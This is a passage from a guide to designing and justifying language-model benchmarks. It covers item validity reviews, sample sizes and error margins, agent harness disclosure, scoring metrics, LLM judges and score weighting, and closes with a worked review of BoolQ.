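Answering Question 8 requires evidence that the items capture their targets, and this evidence usually comes from a review by experts or users. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) reviewed four datasets of contrasting sentence pairs for measuring stereotypes in language systems. In two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the builders test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. They assume that an unbiased model would do so half the time.

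Some of the supposed stereotypes are facts. One StereoSet item starts with "Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan" and continues with "Most people there are Muslim". This is true, so a model that assigns it a high probability may only be reflecting facts about Afghanistan, yet StereoSet would count the preference as bias. Other items, such as a CrowS-Pairs item about betting on a Scottish or an American horse, have nothing to do with harmful stereotypes.

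Whole sets of items also had design faults. StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes the description, as in "The mother was caring" and "The mother was mean". Blodgett and colleagues point out that the more harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers. These pairs can't test for that stereotype because they never mention fathers. Careful answers to Question 7 might have exposed this problem before anyone wrote an item.

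For the review, four of the researchers independently inspected items from all four datasets and noted anything that seemed wrong. They merged their notes into a list of pitfalls, then used it to label a random sample of 100 items from each dataset, or all 120 for Winogender, the smallest. The share of items with no pitfalls ranged from zero for one part of StereoSet to 58 per cent for Winogender, and was 3 per cent for CrowS-Pairs.

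This is a strict standard, since a single typing error disqualifies an item. But even when the researchers disregarded spelling, grammar and similar problems, the share of CrowS-Pairs items that passed rose only to 7 per cent. The researchers used their own judgment of what makes a good item, and others might accept some that they rejected, but a different panel would probably not have approved most of the items in StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs.

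The handbook team could copy this review's open-ended first step. It could give two HR officers 100 questions and the handbooks, but not the team's table, and ask them what an assistant would need to do to answer each question. If the officers think that a question in the "combine passages" row needs only one passage, the team should move or rewrite that question. If the officers had reviewed the original pool, they might also have noticed that every question had an answer.

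### Checking what is inside a benchmark

People choosing an existing benchmark face a related problem, because its name and description may be a poor guide to its items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds items to match a need described in plain words, such as "organic chemistry". The tool searches 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks in about five seconds.

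The search has three stages:

1. A language model writes three sample test items that would suit the user's need, in formats such as multiple choice or fill in the blank.
2. The tool turns these samples into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the closest items in the database.
3. A language model removes items that are clearly off topic.

The first stage helps because a benchmark item rarely mentions the skill it tests. On a set of broad topics, a language model judged 89 per cent of the items retrieved with this stage at least partly relevant, compared with 76 per cent when the tool searched for the user's own words and 53 per cent for an ordinary keyword search.

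Ten NLP practitioners also judged the results, giving 4,260 ratings for 71 needs, with three people rating each item. If a partly relevant item counts as half, average relevance was 96 per cent for broad topics, 74 per cent for everyday applications and 70 per cent for new needs that practitioners had suggested. The first two figures are probably too high, because for those sets the practitioners rated only the ten needs where the language model had judged the tool's results to be best. Agreement between raters was slight to moderate, though they mostly disagreed about whether an item was relevant or partly relevant.

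Diddee and colleagues then used the tool to look for gaps in coverage. They took 20 broad skills and searched for six versions of each, changing one detail at a time. For writing a function in a given programming language, these were the shares of retrieved items that were fully relevant:

| Language | Relevant items |
|---|---|
| Python | 86.7% |
| C++ | 74.1% |
| Rust | 47.8% |
| JavaScript | 34.6% |
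| Java | 28.6% |
| Go | 10.0% |

A company that writes its software in Go might therefore not learn much from a high score for "code generation". The gaps were smaller for creative writing, where the share was 75.9 per cent for fantasy and 51.7 per cent for historical fiction.

These percentages cover only the items the tool retrieved, so the low figure for Go could mean that the tool missed suitable items. A keyword search found the same trends, which makes this less likely. A language model made all the relevance judgments in this part of the study, and its judgments had been more lenient than the practitioners' on some earlier searches. The figures are good enough to show where coverage is thin, but a company should read the retrieved items before relying on them.

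Even relevant items can rank models differently from an established benchmark. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on established benchmarks and again on items retrieved for the same needs. The rankings matched well for some needs but were partly reversed for others. Models near the top on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank almost last on items about the same religion from HellaSwag, where models complete a passage. A search for "solving puzzles" returned a request for help with a first crossword, while the established benchmark had questions about the colours of objects in a row. If the handbook team finds suitable items this way, it still has to justify them under Question 7, like any other reused data.

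### How many items are enough

Some simple arithmetic helps with Question 13, where the builders explain why they have enough items. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a system that scores 80 per cent, this gives:

| Number of items | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 72.2% to 87.8% |
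| 164 (the size of HumanEval) | 6.1 points | 73.9% to 86.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The margin for a part of the test depends only on the items in that part. If 100 of the handbook team's 1,000 questions have no answer in the handbook, the score on those has a margin of 7.8 points, however precise the total score is. If the team picked 200 questions at random from its original pool, it could expect only seven about unusual rules, far too few to report on. The team would do better to set the number of questions for each row of the table and choose at random within each row.

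Builders can also choose the number of items based on the difference they want to detect. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that includes a calculator for this. By the standard formula, a test needs about 900 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between systems with true accuracies of 80 and 85 per cent, and about 6,000 if the accuracies are 80 and 82 per cent.

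These figures treat the two systems' results as unrelated, but some items are hard for every system, so comparing the two item by item usually gives a more precise result. Suppose that on 1,000 items, only system A is right on 60, only system B is right on 40, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A leads by 2 points. The margin of error on that lead is just under 2 points if the team compares the systems item by item, but about 3.5 points if it compares only their totals.

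### What the margin leaves out

The simple margin covers only the chance involved in which items ended up in the test. It assumes that the items are a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. If the handbook team took all its handbooks from technology companies, a hospital could not use the margin to judge how an assistant would do with hospital policies. The margin also leaves out errors in the answer key, the effect of the wording of the instructions, and the possibility that models saw the items in training, so a benchmark with a tiny margin can still measure the wrong thing.

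The items also have to be independent, and often they aren't. The handbook team has about 20 questions on each of 50 handbooks. If an assistant misunderstands the layout of one handbook, it may get many of that handbook's questions wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets either all or none of the questions on each handbook right, the team effectively has only 50 items, and the margin is 11.1 points instead of 2.5. Real cases are usually milder, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error, and so the margin. Four questions on each of 250 handbooks would therefore be better evidence than 20 on each of 50.

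Running the same item several times shows how much a model's answers vary, but it does not solve this problem because it adds no new items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that applied to the 1,000-item test, its true margin of error would be about 4 to 6 points.

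### Which items to use

For HELM, Liang and colleagues used at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but Liu and colleagues found no description of how those items were chosen. The margin of 2.5 points depends on random selection. The first 1,000 items in a file of film reviews sorted by title, for example, may cover only a few films. The HELM paper could have explained the selection in one sentence. SuperGLUE's builders reused the existing test sets of the datasets they included, without describing how the original builders had made them or why they were still suitable.

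Liang and colleagues admit that some of their claims may not be statistically significant because they used 1,000 items instead of full test sets. Later research supplies some of the evidence needed to answer Question 14. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew random samples of HELM's items and scenarios to see how much the results for 37 models changed.

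The choice of items within each dataset made little difference to HELM's overall ranking. With a tenth of the items, the models came out in nearly the same order. But models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places even with all the items, and Perlitz and colleagues conclude that it is "pointless" to discuss which model is best. The choice of scenarios mattered much more. A different set could easily have given HELM a different ranking and winner.

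So HELM's cap was probably a reasonable way to save money, at least for ranking models overall. Builders who need to cut costs should generally use fewer items from each dataset before dropping whole datasets. Perlitz and colleagues treat HELM's scenarios as a random draw from equally good alternatives, although Liang and colleagues chose them deliberately. Perlitz and colleagues also test only whether the results are stable, and a ranking based on BoolQ's bias scores could be stable without measuring bias.

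After filling the gaps in its pool, the handbook team might answer the three assembly questions like this:

> Question 12: The benchmark uses 1,000 questions, 200 for each of the five things a system has to do. There are four questions on each of 250 handbooks. Within these limits, the team chose the questions at random from a pool of 2,400. Question 13: At 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error for each group of 200 is at least 5.5 points. Groups of this size can show that an assistant often fails at one of the five, but can't separate close competitors. Question 14: The team drew ten more sets of 1,000 questions in the same way and tested eight assistants on each. The same three assistants were the top three in nine of the ten sets. The team has not yet tested whether the results hold for handbooks from outside the UK.

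## Justifying test conditions, metrics and aggregation

Once a team has its items, it has to decide how to run them, how to score each response and how to combine the scores. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks first. In the ECBD worksheet, Questions 9 to 11 cover the test conditions, Questions 15 to 17 cover the scoring of a single response, and Questions 18 to 20 cover the combined result.

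### What to record about a run

A good answer to Question 9 gives another team enough detail to repeat the run. For a model that answers a single prompt, this means the exact prompt and a few settings. An agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, requires a longer record. The software around the model, which researchers call a *harness* or *scaffold*, controls what the model sees at each step, runs its tools and determines when to retry or stop.

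*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Harness Card" for recording these choices. The table combines the card's main entries with the settings that matter for any prompted model.

| Setting | For any prompted model | Also for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of use | Name and version of the harness |
| Instructions | The full prompt | Anything the harness adds at each step |
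| Examples | How many, their text and their source | Any demonstrations the harness loads |
| Sampling | Temperature (how random the choice of words is), longest permitted answer, number of runs | Rules for retrying after an error |
| Tools | Any search engine or calculator | Every tool, its description and its error messages |
| Context | What happens to input that is too long | How the harness shortens or stores earlier steps |
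| Limits | Time and cost per answer | Steps, time, cost, processing power and memory per task |
| Checks | Any second pass over the answer | Self-checks, permissions, and when a person must approve an action |

Even the source of the examples can matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official agents for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's airline test set. A reader who knew only that the agent had "some examples" could not have discovered the overlap.

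### When a setting looks like a capability

Suppose the staff-handbook team reports that assistant A scores 84 per cent on 1,000 questions and assistant B scores 76. The team limited every answer to 300 words. B, which reasons at length before answering, reached the limit before finishing on 100 questions, and the scoring program marked all of those wrong. On the other 900, B was right 760 times, which is also 84 per cent. The word limit could explain the whole gap, although the 100 questions may have been harder than average. If the team doesn't mention the limit, readers will conclude that A is better at answering from a handbook.

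A single run can mislead readers in the same way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which people often choose to make results repeatable. A two-point lead based on one run per agent is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

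The harness can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. The minimal harness had no way to recover from errors. The improved one shortened the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one added self-checks and could return to an earlier state. These were the average percentages of tasks solved:

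| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved them by only 2.5 to 5. If one company tested GLM-5.1 in the full harness and another tested GPT-5.4 in the minimal one, GLM-5.1 would appear to be 10.5 points ahead, even though it is 2.5 points behind when both run in the minimal harness.

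The design favours this result to some extent, because Zhang and colleagues picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard but harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200. Their experiment shows that an unreported harness can easily outweigh the difference between similar models, but not that harnesses generally matter more than models.

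Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked at a wider range of tasks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank what they test. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Adding more tasks of the same kind, even an unlimited number, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because every new task would be run with the same few harnesses. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough, since each had only two or three harnesses, but the difference between the two ranges is large.

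If the answer to Question 1 is a complete system, builders should therefore name the harness next to the score, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page does. If the answer is a model, Hardy and colleagues recommend running that model in several harnesses.

### Conditions that suit every model

Question 10 is about whether the test conditions suit everything the benchmark tests. HELM used the same prompt template and the same five worked examples per dataset for every model. BoolQ and SuperGLUE have no such rules, so two teams can report scores from quite different procedures. Liu and colleagues recommend that users of such benchmarks report the procedure they used.

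Identical test conditions can be unfair, because some models respond badly to prompt formats that others handle well. If each developer chooses the settings instead, the score partly measures how much effort the developer put into tuning. The intended use can determine which approach to take. HR departments buy finished assistants, so the handbook team should test each one as the vendor supplies it, perhaps with the same limit on cost. A linguist who wants to know which grammatical rules a model has learned has more reason to keep the prompt fixed.

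To answer Question 11, builders need evidence that the test conditions don't distort the results. The handbook team could run 200 questions with three versions of the instructions. If the assistants rank differently from one version to another, the team should use several versions in the real test and report the spread.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do through a command line, provides a good example of such evidence. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on version 2.0 differed by 6 points between the most and least generous computing resources. For version 4.0, the maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than agents were likely to need. They then chose settings that did not affect the final scores, including a limit of eight hours per task.

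They also report an exception for the model Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output. They had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs. Readers can take this into account when comparing Sonnet 5 with other models. An answer to Question 10 should include such exceptions.

Conditions also change when maintainers update a benchmark. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how each update affects old results. If the first digit changes, users have to rerun the agents, for example because the tasks or time limits are different. If the second changes, they only have to rescore the saved responses, and if the third changes, the old scores still hold.

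Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of a benchmark and fixed them in version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the agents' ranking barely changed. Someone who compared scores from the two versions could mistake the effect of the fixes for an improvement in the agents.

### Why "standard" is not a reason

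As the ROUGE-2 example showed, calling a metric "standard" does not justify it. Following prior work, another defence that Liu and colleagues found, does not justify it either, because the earlier builders may never have tested the metric. If each team cites the one before, a metric can become standard without anyone testing it.

Comparing new results with old ones is a legitimate reason to keep a familiar metric, and builders who keep one for this reason should say so. But that only justifies reporting the familiar metric alongside a better one.

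A proper answer to Question 16 connects the metric to the definition of the capability. The handbook team might write that its scoring program accepts any answer that contains the main fact from the answer key, because an assistant that gives this fact has told the employee what the handbook says. The weakness of this metric is that an answer can contain the right fact and then contradict it.

To find out how much this matters, the team could ask two HR officers to judge 200 answers separately, without seeing the program's marks. Suppose the officers agree on 190 answers and judge 152 of those correct. The program gives the same verdict on 171 of the 190, or 90 per cent.

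That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that accepted every answer would match the officers 80 per cent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts an answer. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If 16 of the program's 19 errors are correct answers it rejected and the other 3 are wrong answers it accepted, kappa is about 0.72.

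The team should also read the 19 answers. If 12 of the 16 wrongly rejected answers come from one assistant that spells out numbers, the program is biased against that assistant, which the team can't detect from the total alone.

### HELM's count of names

HELM describes its metric for social bias in detail but leaves the main choices unexplained. For racial bias, the words the metric counts include surnames, such as "gomez" and "martinez" for the group "Hispanic". The metric then compares the counts with a uniform distribution, in which every group appears equally often. HELM describes the groups and word lists well enough for someone else to repeat the count, so it largely answers Question 15.

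Liu and colleagues found little justification for the groups or the uniform distribution. The groups are White, Hispanic and Asian, so a model could leave Black people out of every story without affecting the score. The builders may have had a practical reason, such as the availability of name lists, but that would not make the result a measure of racial bias in general. Surnames are also an uncertain guide to race, since a name such as Lee is common among both White and Asian people.

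The uniform distribution is harder to defend, because the right proportions depend on the task. Suppose a model summarises ten news articles about the Mexican government. Accurate summaries will contain many more Hispanic surnames than Asian ones, and the metric will count this as bias. A model could improve its score by adding people who do not appear in the articles. For summaries, the proportions in the articles would be a better reference. For invented stories about doctors, equal proportions might be reasonable, but so might the proportions among doctors in a particular country. These options reflect different ideas of fairness, and under Question 16 the builders would have to choose one and defend it.

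The metric also ignores what the text says about people. A model that mentioned all three groups equally often, but always made one of them the criminal, would get a perfect score. The builders could support the metric under Question 17 by asking people from those groups to rate a sample of outputs for bias and checking whether the ratings correlate with the scores.

### Correct answers that lose marks

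A scoring rule can also fail on much simpler material. In October 2026, Nayeem and Rafiei published an experiment on how two benchmarks score correct answers written in a different but equally valid way. They took answers that matched the benchmarks' reference answers, changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time, and scored both versions. The experiment involved no models, so any change in the score came from the scoring rule.

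The first benchmark was DROP, in which models answer questions about a paragraph, often by counting or comparing. Its *exact match* score requires the whole answer to match the reference after some tidying, while its *token F1* score gives partial credit for shared words. The second was TruthfulQA, where the rule accepts an answer if it is closer to one of the listed correct references than to the incorrect ones. Nayeem and Rafiei measured closeness with several formulas that count shared words and phrases, including BLEU and ROUGE.

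| Score | Original answers | Rewritten answers | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, exact match | 100.0 | 33.3 | −66.7 (−92.3 to −36.4) |
| DROP, token F1 | 100.0 | 77.2 | −22.8 (−41.6 to −5.2) |
| TruthfulQA, correct by BLEU | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| TruthfulQA, correct by ROUGE-1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| TruthfulQA, correct by ROUGE-2 | 100.0 | 93.9 | −6.1 (−16.1 to 0.0) |
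| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 similarity to a correct reference | 100.0 | 88.9 | −11.1 (−13.5 to −9.0) |

The intervals for the DROP result are so wide because it comes from only 12 pairs of answers to 11 questions, six with a change of spelling and six with a change of date format. The starting score is 100 per cent because Nayeem and Rafiei kept only original answers that earned full marks. Since these are constructed answers, the experiment doesn't show how many points a real model would lose, which would depend on how often its answers contain such words and dates.

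The date variants all kept full credit under token F1, because "April 21, 2025" and "21 April 2025" contain the same words. The spelling variants lost 45.7 points on average, because "city centre" shares only one of its two words with "city center", and "colour" and "color" count as different words.

The TruthfulQA result is based on 33 pairs from 25 questions. Spelling changes in 28 pairs, time format in three and date format in two. A British spelling usually makes an answer less similar to the correct reference, but the answer can still be closer to that reference than to any incorrect one. The rule is therefore more tolerant of spelling changes, but this doesn't show that it can recognise a true answer in unfamiliar words.

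The intervals from 0.0 to 0.0 mean only that no verdict in the sample changed; the true rate could still be above zero. If one question in ten had this problem, a sample of 25 would still have about a 7 per cent chance of including none.

Builders can run this kind of test in an afternoon. They should rewrite a few dozen reference answers in every form they would accept from a person, score them, and fix the scoring rule or extend the answer key where a correct version fails. They should list the differences the rule ignores, such as capitalization, under Question 15, and they can report the test results under Question 17.

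### Using a language model as the judge

Many benchmark builders now use a language model to score responses because it can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. They also have to document and test this judge, including its prompt and settings.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, published in September 2026, provide a form for this. It has 45 questions on five cards:

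- **Context** covers the application and its risks, the material that the judge scores, the audience, and the background of the people running the evaluation.
- **Evaluation criteria** covers what the judge should measure, how the team chose and validated the criteria, and what they miss.
- **Prototyping** covers a pilot study, including the models and prompts that the team tried and why it stopped adjusting them.
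- **Pipeline** covers the final judge: its version, date of access, settings, cost and full prompt, and how the team computes a score from its output.
- **Evaluation** covers how the team checked the scores, what limitations remain, and what harm wrong scores could do.

The prototyping card covers the pilot, which the ECBD worksheet has no separate question for. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with human ratings will probably overstate the agreement, because some of it is luck. Disclosing all 20 prompts lets readers allow for this, but checking the chosen prompt on new answers is better. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest including both randomly chosen and deliberately difficult cases in the pilot.

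They also warn against assuming a judge that worked in one study will work in another, which is the same mistake as calling a metric "standard". A judge that agrees with readers about the quality of news summaries may be poor at noticing when an assistant has invented a holiday policy.

Chehbouni and colleagues derived the cards from a review of research on summarisation, safety and data labelling. They report no user study or completed card, so there is no direct evidence yet that the cards improve evaluations. The argument for using them is that they cover faults other researchers have measured. For example, a judge that compares two answers may prefer whichever comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped, but still did so sometimes. *Reliability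 without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, warns that reporting kappa can give false reassurance unless the team also swaps the answer order and repeats the judgments.

For the handbook benchmark, the team could compare the judge with the two HR officers, as it would for a scoring program. It should also save the responses so that it can rescore them all if the judge changes. Companies can update or withdraw a model without notice, so an assistant tested in March and another tested in June may have been scored by different models under the same name.

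### Combining the scores

Suppose the handbook team reports two scores for each assistant. One is for settled questions, which the handbook answers. The other is for open questions, which the assistant should say the handbook doesn't answer.

| | Settled questions | Open questions | Equal weights | Weights of 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| Model B | 70 | 68 | 69 | 68.6 |

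Model A wins by one point if the two scores are weighted equally, but model B wins by 6.6 points if the weights are 30 and 70 per cent. The underlying scores are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the combined score is relying on a decision about what matters.

The team can't avoid this decision by leaving out the weights. If the benchmark has 800 settled questions and 200 open ones, a simple average over all 1,000 gives the settled questions a weight of 80 per cent. A then wins by 82 to 69.6, only because settled questions were easier to write and the team wrote more of them.

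The intended use is a better source of weights. For example, 60 per cent of employees' questions might be settled and 40 per cent open. HR managers might estimate that a mistake on an open question does 3.5 times as much damage as one on a settled question, because nothing in the handbook would contradict an invented policy. Multiplying frequency by damage gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for settled questions and 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 for open ones, or weights of 30 and 70 per cent.

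The estimate of 3.5 is the weakest part of this argument, so the team should check whether a different value would change the result. B leads whenever open questions carry more than about 53 per cent of the weight. With these frequencies, that means a mistake on an open question does at least 1.7 times as much damage as a mistake on another question. Managers should therefore choose B whether they think the figure is 2 or 5. But if they thought all mistakes were equally bad, open questions would carry 40 per cent of the weight, and A would win by 74 to 69.2.

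The team's answers could read as follows:

> Question 18: The benchmark reports separate scores for settled and open questions, and a combined score that weights them at 30 and 70 per cent. Question 19: The weights reflect how often employees ask each kind of question and how much damage a mistake does. They are meant for HR departments choosing an assistant that employees will use without supervision. Other users should apply their own weights to the separate scores. Model B leads model A if open questions count for more than 53 per cent. Question 20: The frequencies come from 300 questions that employees sent to three HR departments. The estimate of damage comes from 12 HR managers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 6. The team has not yet tested whether the combined score predicts how many employees receive wrong advice.

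Any average lets a strength make up for a weakness. If a department would never accept an assistant that invents policies half the time, the team should set a minimum score for open questions and exclude A whatever its total.

Repeated runs raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task, and every attempt is independent. Over five attempts at each task, its average success rate is 60 per cent, but it solves about 99 per cent of tasks at least once and only 8 per cent every time. A programmer who can check each attempt and try again may care about how many tasks the agent solves at least once, while a company that leaves the agent unsupervised should care more about how many it solves every time. Under Question 18, builders should state which of these three rates they report.

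Results that were not used to calculate a combined score can provide evidence of its validity. Hardy and colleagues ranked models across the nine agent benchmarks in two ways, using a simple mean of the scores and a statistical model that tried to separate a model's lasting advantage from the effects of particular harnesses and benchmarks. They then compared both rankings with four other benchmarks. On average, the simple mean put about 73 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the outside benchmark, and the statistical model about 89 per cent. These figures are imprecise because each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. The handbook team could run a similar check by having a few departments try several assistants, then seeing whether the combined score or the simple mean better predicts which assistants give employees the fewest wrong answers.

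## A worked example: reviewing BoolQ with the worksheet

BoolQ is a good benchmark to practise on because its paper is short and people still run it. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents 16,000 yes-or-no questions, each paired with a paragraph from Wikipedia. For example, "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" is paired with a paragraph about the Great Storm of 1987.

The questions are real Google searches. Clark and colleagues kept searches that began with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can", and that returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then rejected unclear questions, looked for a passage on the page that answered the question, and marked the answer as yes or no. Clark and colleagues left out questions that the page didn't answer.

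### Four levels for judging an answer

A reviewer can give each part of the design one of four levels:

- Absent: the builders do not report what they decided.
- Described: they report the decision but give no reason for it.
- Justified: they give a reason that connects the decision to the capability or the use, and that could turn out to be wrong.
- Supported: they also give evidence that tests the reason.

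"Supported" means only that relevant evidence exists, and that evidence may be weak. Reviewers should copy the sentence they relied on next to each level so that a second reviewer can check it.

The table applies these levels to BoolQ, using only the original paper. The first two rows have no entries for reasons or evidence because the worksheet only requires a description of the intended use.

| Part | What Clark and colleagues report | Their reason | Their evidence | Level |
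|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems to test (Q1) | Models that take a question and a passage and answer yes or no | – | – | Described |
| Users and decisions (Q2) | Not stated | – | – | Absent |
| Capability (Q3–Q5) | Working out which facts are true or false from a text | It is an essential part of understanding language, and people want answers to such questions | Not stated | Justified |
| Content (Q6–Q8) | 16,000 searches, each with a passage that contains the answer | People who don't know the answer ask questions that take more inference than questions written to order | Only 38.7% of questions need nothing more than recognising a paraphrase; a model that saw only the question barely beat the baseline | Supported |
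| Adaptation (Q9–Q11) | No procedure for other teams to follow | Not stated | Not stated | Absent |
| Assembly (Q12–Q14) | 9,400 questions for training, 3,200 for development and 3,200 for testing; those from an earlier dataset are all in the training set | Not stated | Not stated | Described |
| Evidence extraction (Q15–Q17) | An answer is right if it matches one annotator's label | The labels were accurate enough, and using one annotator per question allowed a larger dataset | On 110 questions, the labels matched the authors' own answers 90% of the time | Supported |
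| Evidence accumulation (Q18–Q20) | The share of right answers: 62.31% on the test set for always answering "yes", and 80.43% for the best model | Not stated | Not stated | Described |

The paper's best evidence is on content. Clark and colleagues trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to answer without seeing the passage. It got 64.48 per cent of the development questions right, hardly better than the 62.17 per cent for always answering "yes". With the passage but not the question, it got 66.74 per cent, so a model of that period needed both to score well.

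Assembly is a borderline case. Clark and colleagues give the sizes of the three sets, but they don't explain how they divided up the questions or why 3,200 are enough for testing. On their poster, Liu and colleagues list BoolQ's assembly method as neither described nor justified, which is a stricter reading than the table's.

Liu and colleagues are also harsher about evidence. They say the BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM papers either don't describe collecting validity evidence or leave it to future work. That seems slightly unfair to BoolQ, since the test without passages does check whether the items work as intended. But the BoolQ paper has no evidence that a high score predicts success elsewhere.

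### What "human accuracy" means here

Clark and colleagues compare their best model's accuracy of 80.43 per cent with a human accuracy of 90 per cent. To get the human figure, three of the authors answered 110 of the questions themselves, settled their disagreements, and checked the annotators' labels against the result. The labels matched on 99 questions. Of the other 11, the authors considered six ambiguous or debatable and blamed five on annotators misunderstanding the passage. Most readers would assume that the 90 per cent was the score of people who took the test.

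Those labels are also BoolQ's answer key, so the 90 per cent mainly measures the key's accuracy. A perfect reader would score between 90 and 95 per cent on these 110 questions, losing marks on the five with wrong labels and on any of the six debatable ones where the reader disagreed with the annotator. The sample is small, and the 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, but the practical ceiling for BoolQ is probably well below 100 per cent.

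A reviewer who copied only "human accuracy: 90%" onto a card would miss this. It affects how to interpret a score of 92%, because a model with that score may have no room left to improve.

### Why the levels don't add up to a score

Converting the levels to points and adding them up can hide a serious gap in the documentation. With 0 for absent and 3 for supported, BoolQ gets 11 points out of a possible 20, since the two rows on intended use can earn only one point each. A benchmark with the highest level in every row except content, where its builders had reported nothing about the items, would get 17. That is much higher than BoolQ's score, even though nobody could tell what the benchmark measured.

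The points also give equal weight to steps that take different amounts of work. A team can move a row from absent to described by writing a paragraph, but moving it from justified to supported may take a study. A check of 110 labels also earns the same 3 points as a check of 3,000.

How much a gap matters depends on who is using the benchmark. BoolQ's missing adaptation method is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to compare scores from ten different papers, but a company that runs all the models itself can choose one prompt and fill the gap in an afternoon. Reviewers should therefore decide which rows matter for their use, set a minimum level for each, and list the changes needed to reach it.

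### Choosing a model for company documents in 2026

Suppose an engineering firm wants a language model to answer employees' questions about its contracts, safety procedures and purchasing rules. The firm will prompt the model without training it. Someone suggests buying the model with the highest BoolQ score.

Some of the worksheet's answers still hold. Employees also ask questions because they don't know the answer, and many of their questions will require inference. In BoolQ, a model has to answer "Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan?" from a passage that mentions three. An employee might similarly ask whether any work on the roof needs a permit, when the safety procedure just lists two jobs that do.

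But one kind of inference in BoolQ could do harm. In 6.6 per cent of the questions that Clark and colleagues analysed, the answer depends on what the passage leaves out. For example, a passage mentions that the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter competed at the US Olympic trials. The right answer to whether the daughter made the team is "no", because the passage would have mentioned it if she had. This inference is sensible with an encyclopedia, but a contract that doesn't mention subcontractors doesn't necessarily forbid them. The firm would want the model to answer that the contract doesn't settle the question.

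"I don't know" is never a correct answer in BoolQ, because every question has a yes or a no. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, added questions that the passage does not answer, making "I don't know" correct for a third of the development set. The accuracy of a system based on BERT fell from 72.88 to 33.64 per cent. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 41 per cent, so something probably went wrong in the training, and the drop exaggerates the difficulty of the task. It is also weak evidence about models from 2026. The result still shows that a system can do fairly well on BoolQ without being able to recognise when the passage does not contain the answer.

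The capability is too narrow in another way. BoolQ's annotators had already found the right passage, which averages 108 tokens (words or parts of words). The firm's model may have to find one clause in a 60-page contract. Clark and colleagues suggest that a version with whole documents would be closer to what users need.

### Old evidence and new models

The test without passages is out of date. BERT couldn't answer most of the questions from memory, but current models can recall much of Wikipedia. Inspect Evals' *BoolQ*, a ready-made version for testing prompted models, gives the example question "is harry potter and the escape from gringotts a roller coaster ride", which many models could answer without reading the passage. They couldn't answer questions about the firm's purchasing rules that way, so some of what BoolQ now measures would be no use to the firm.

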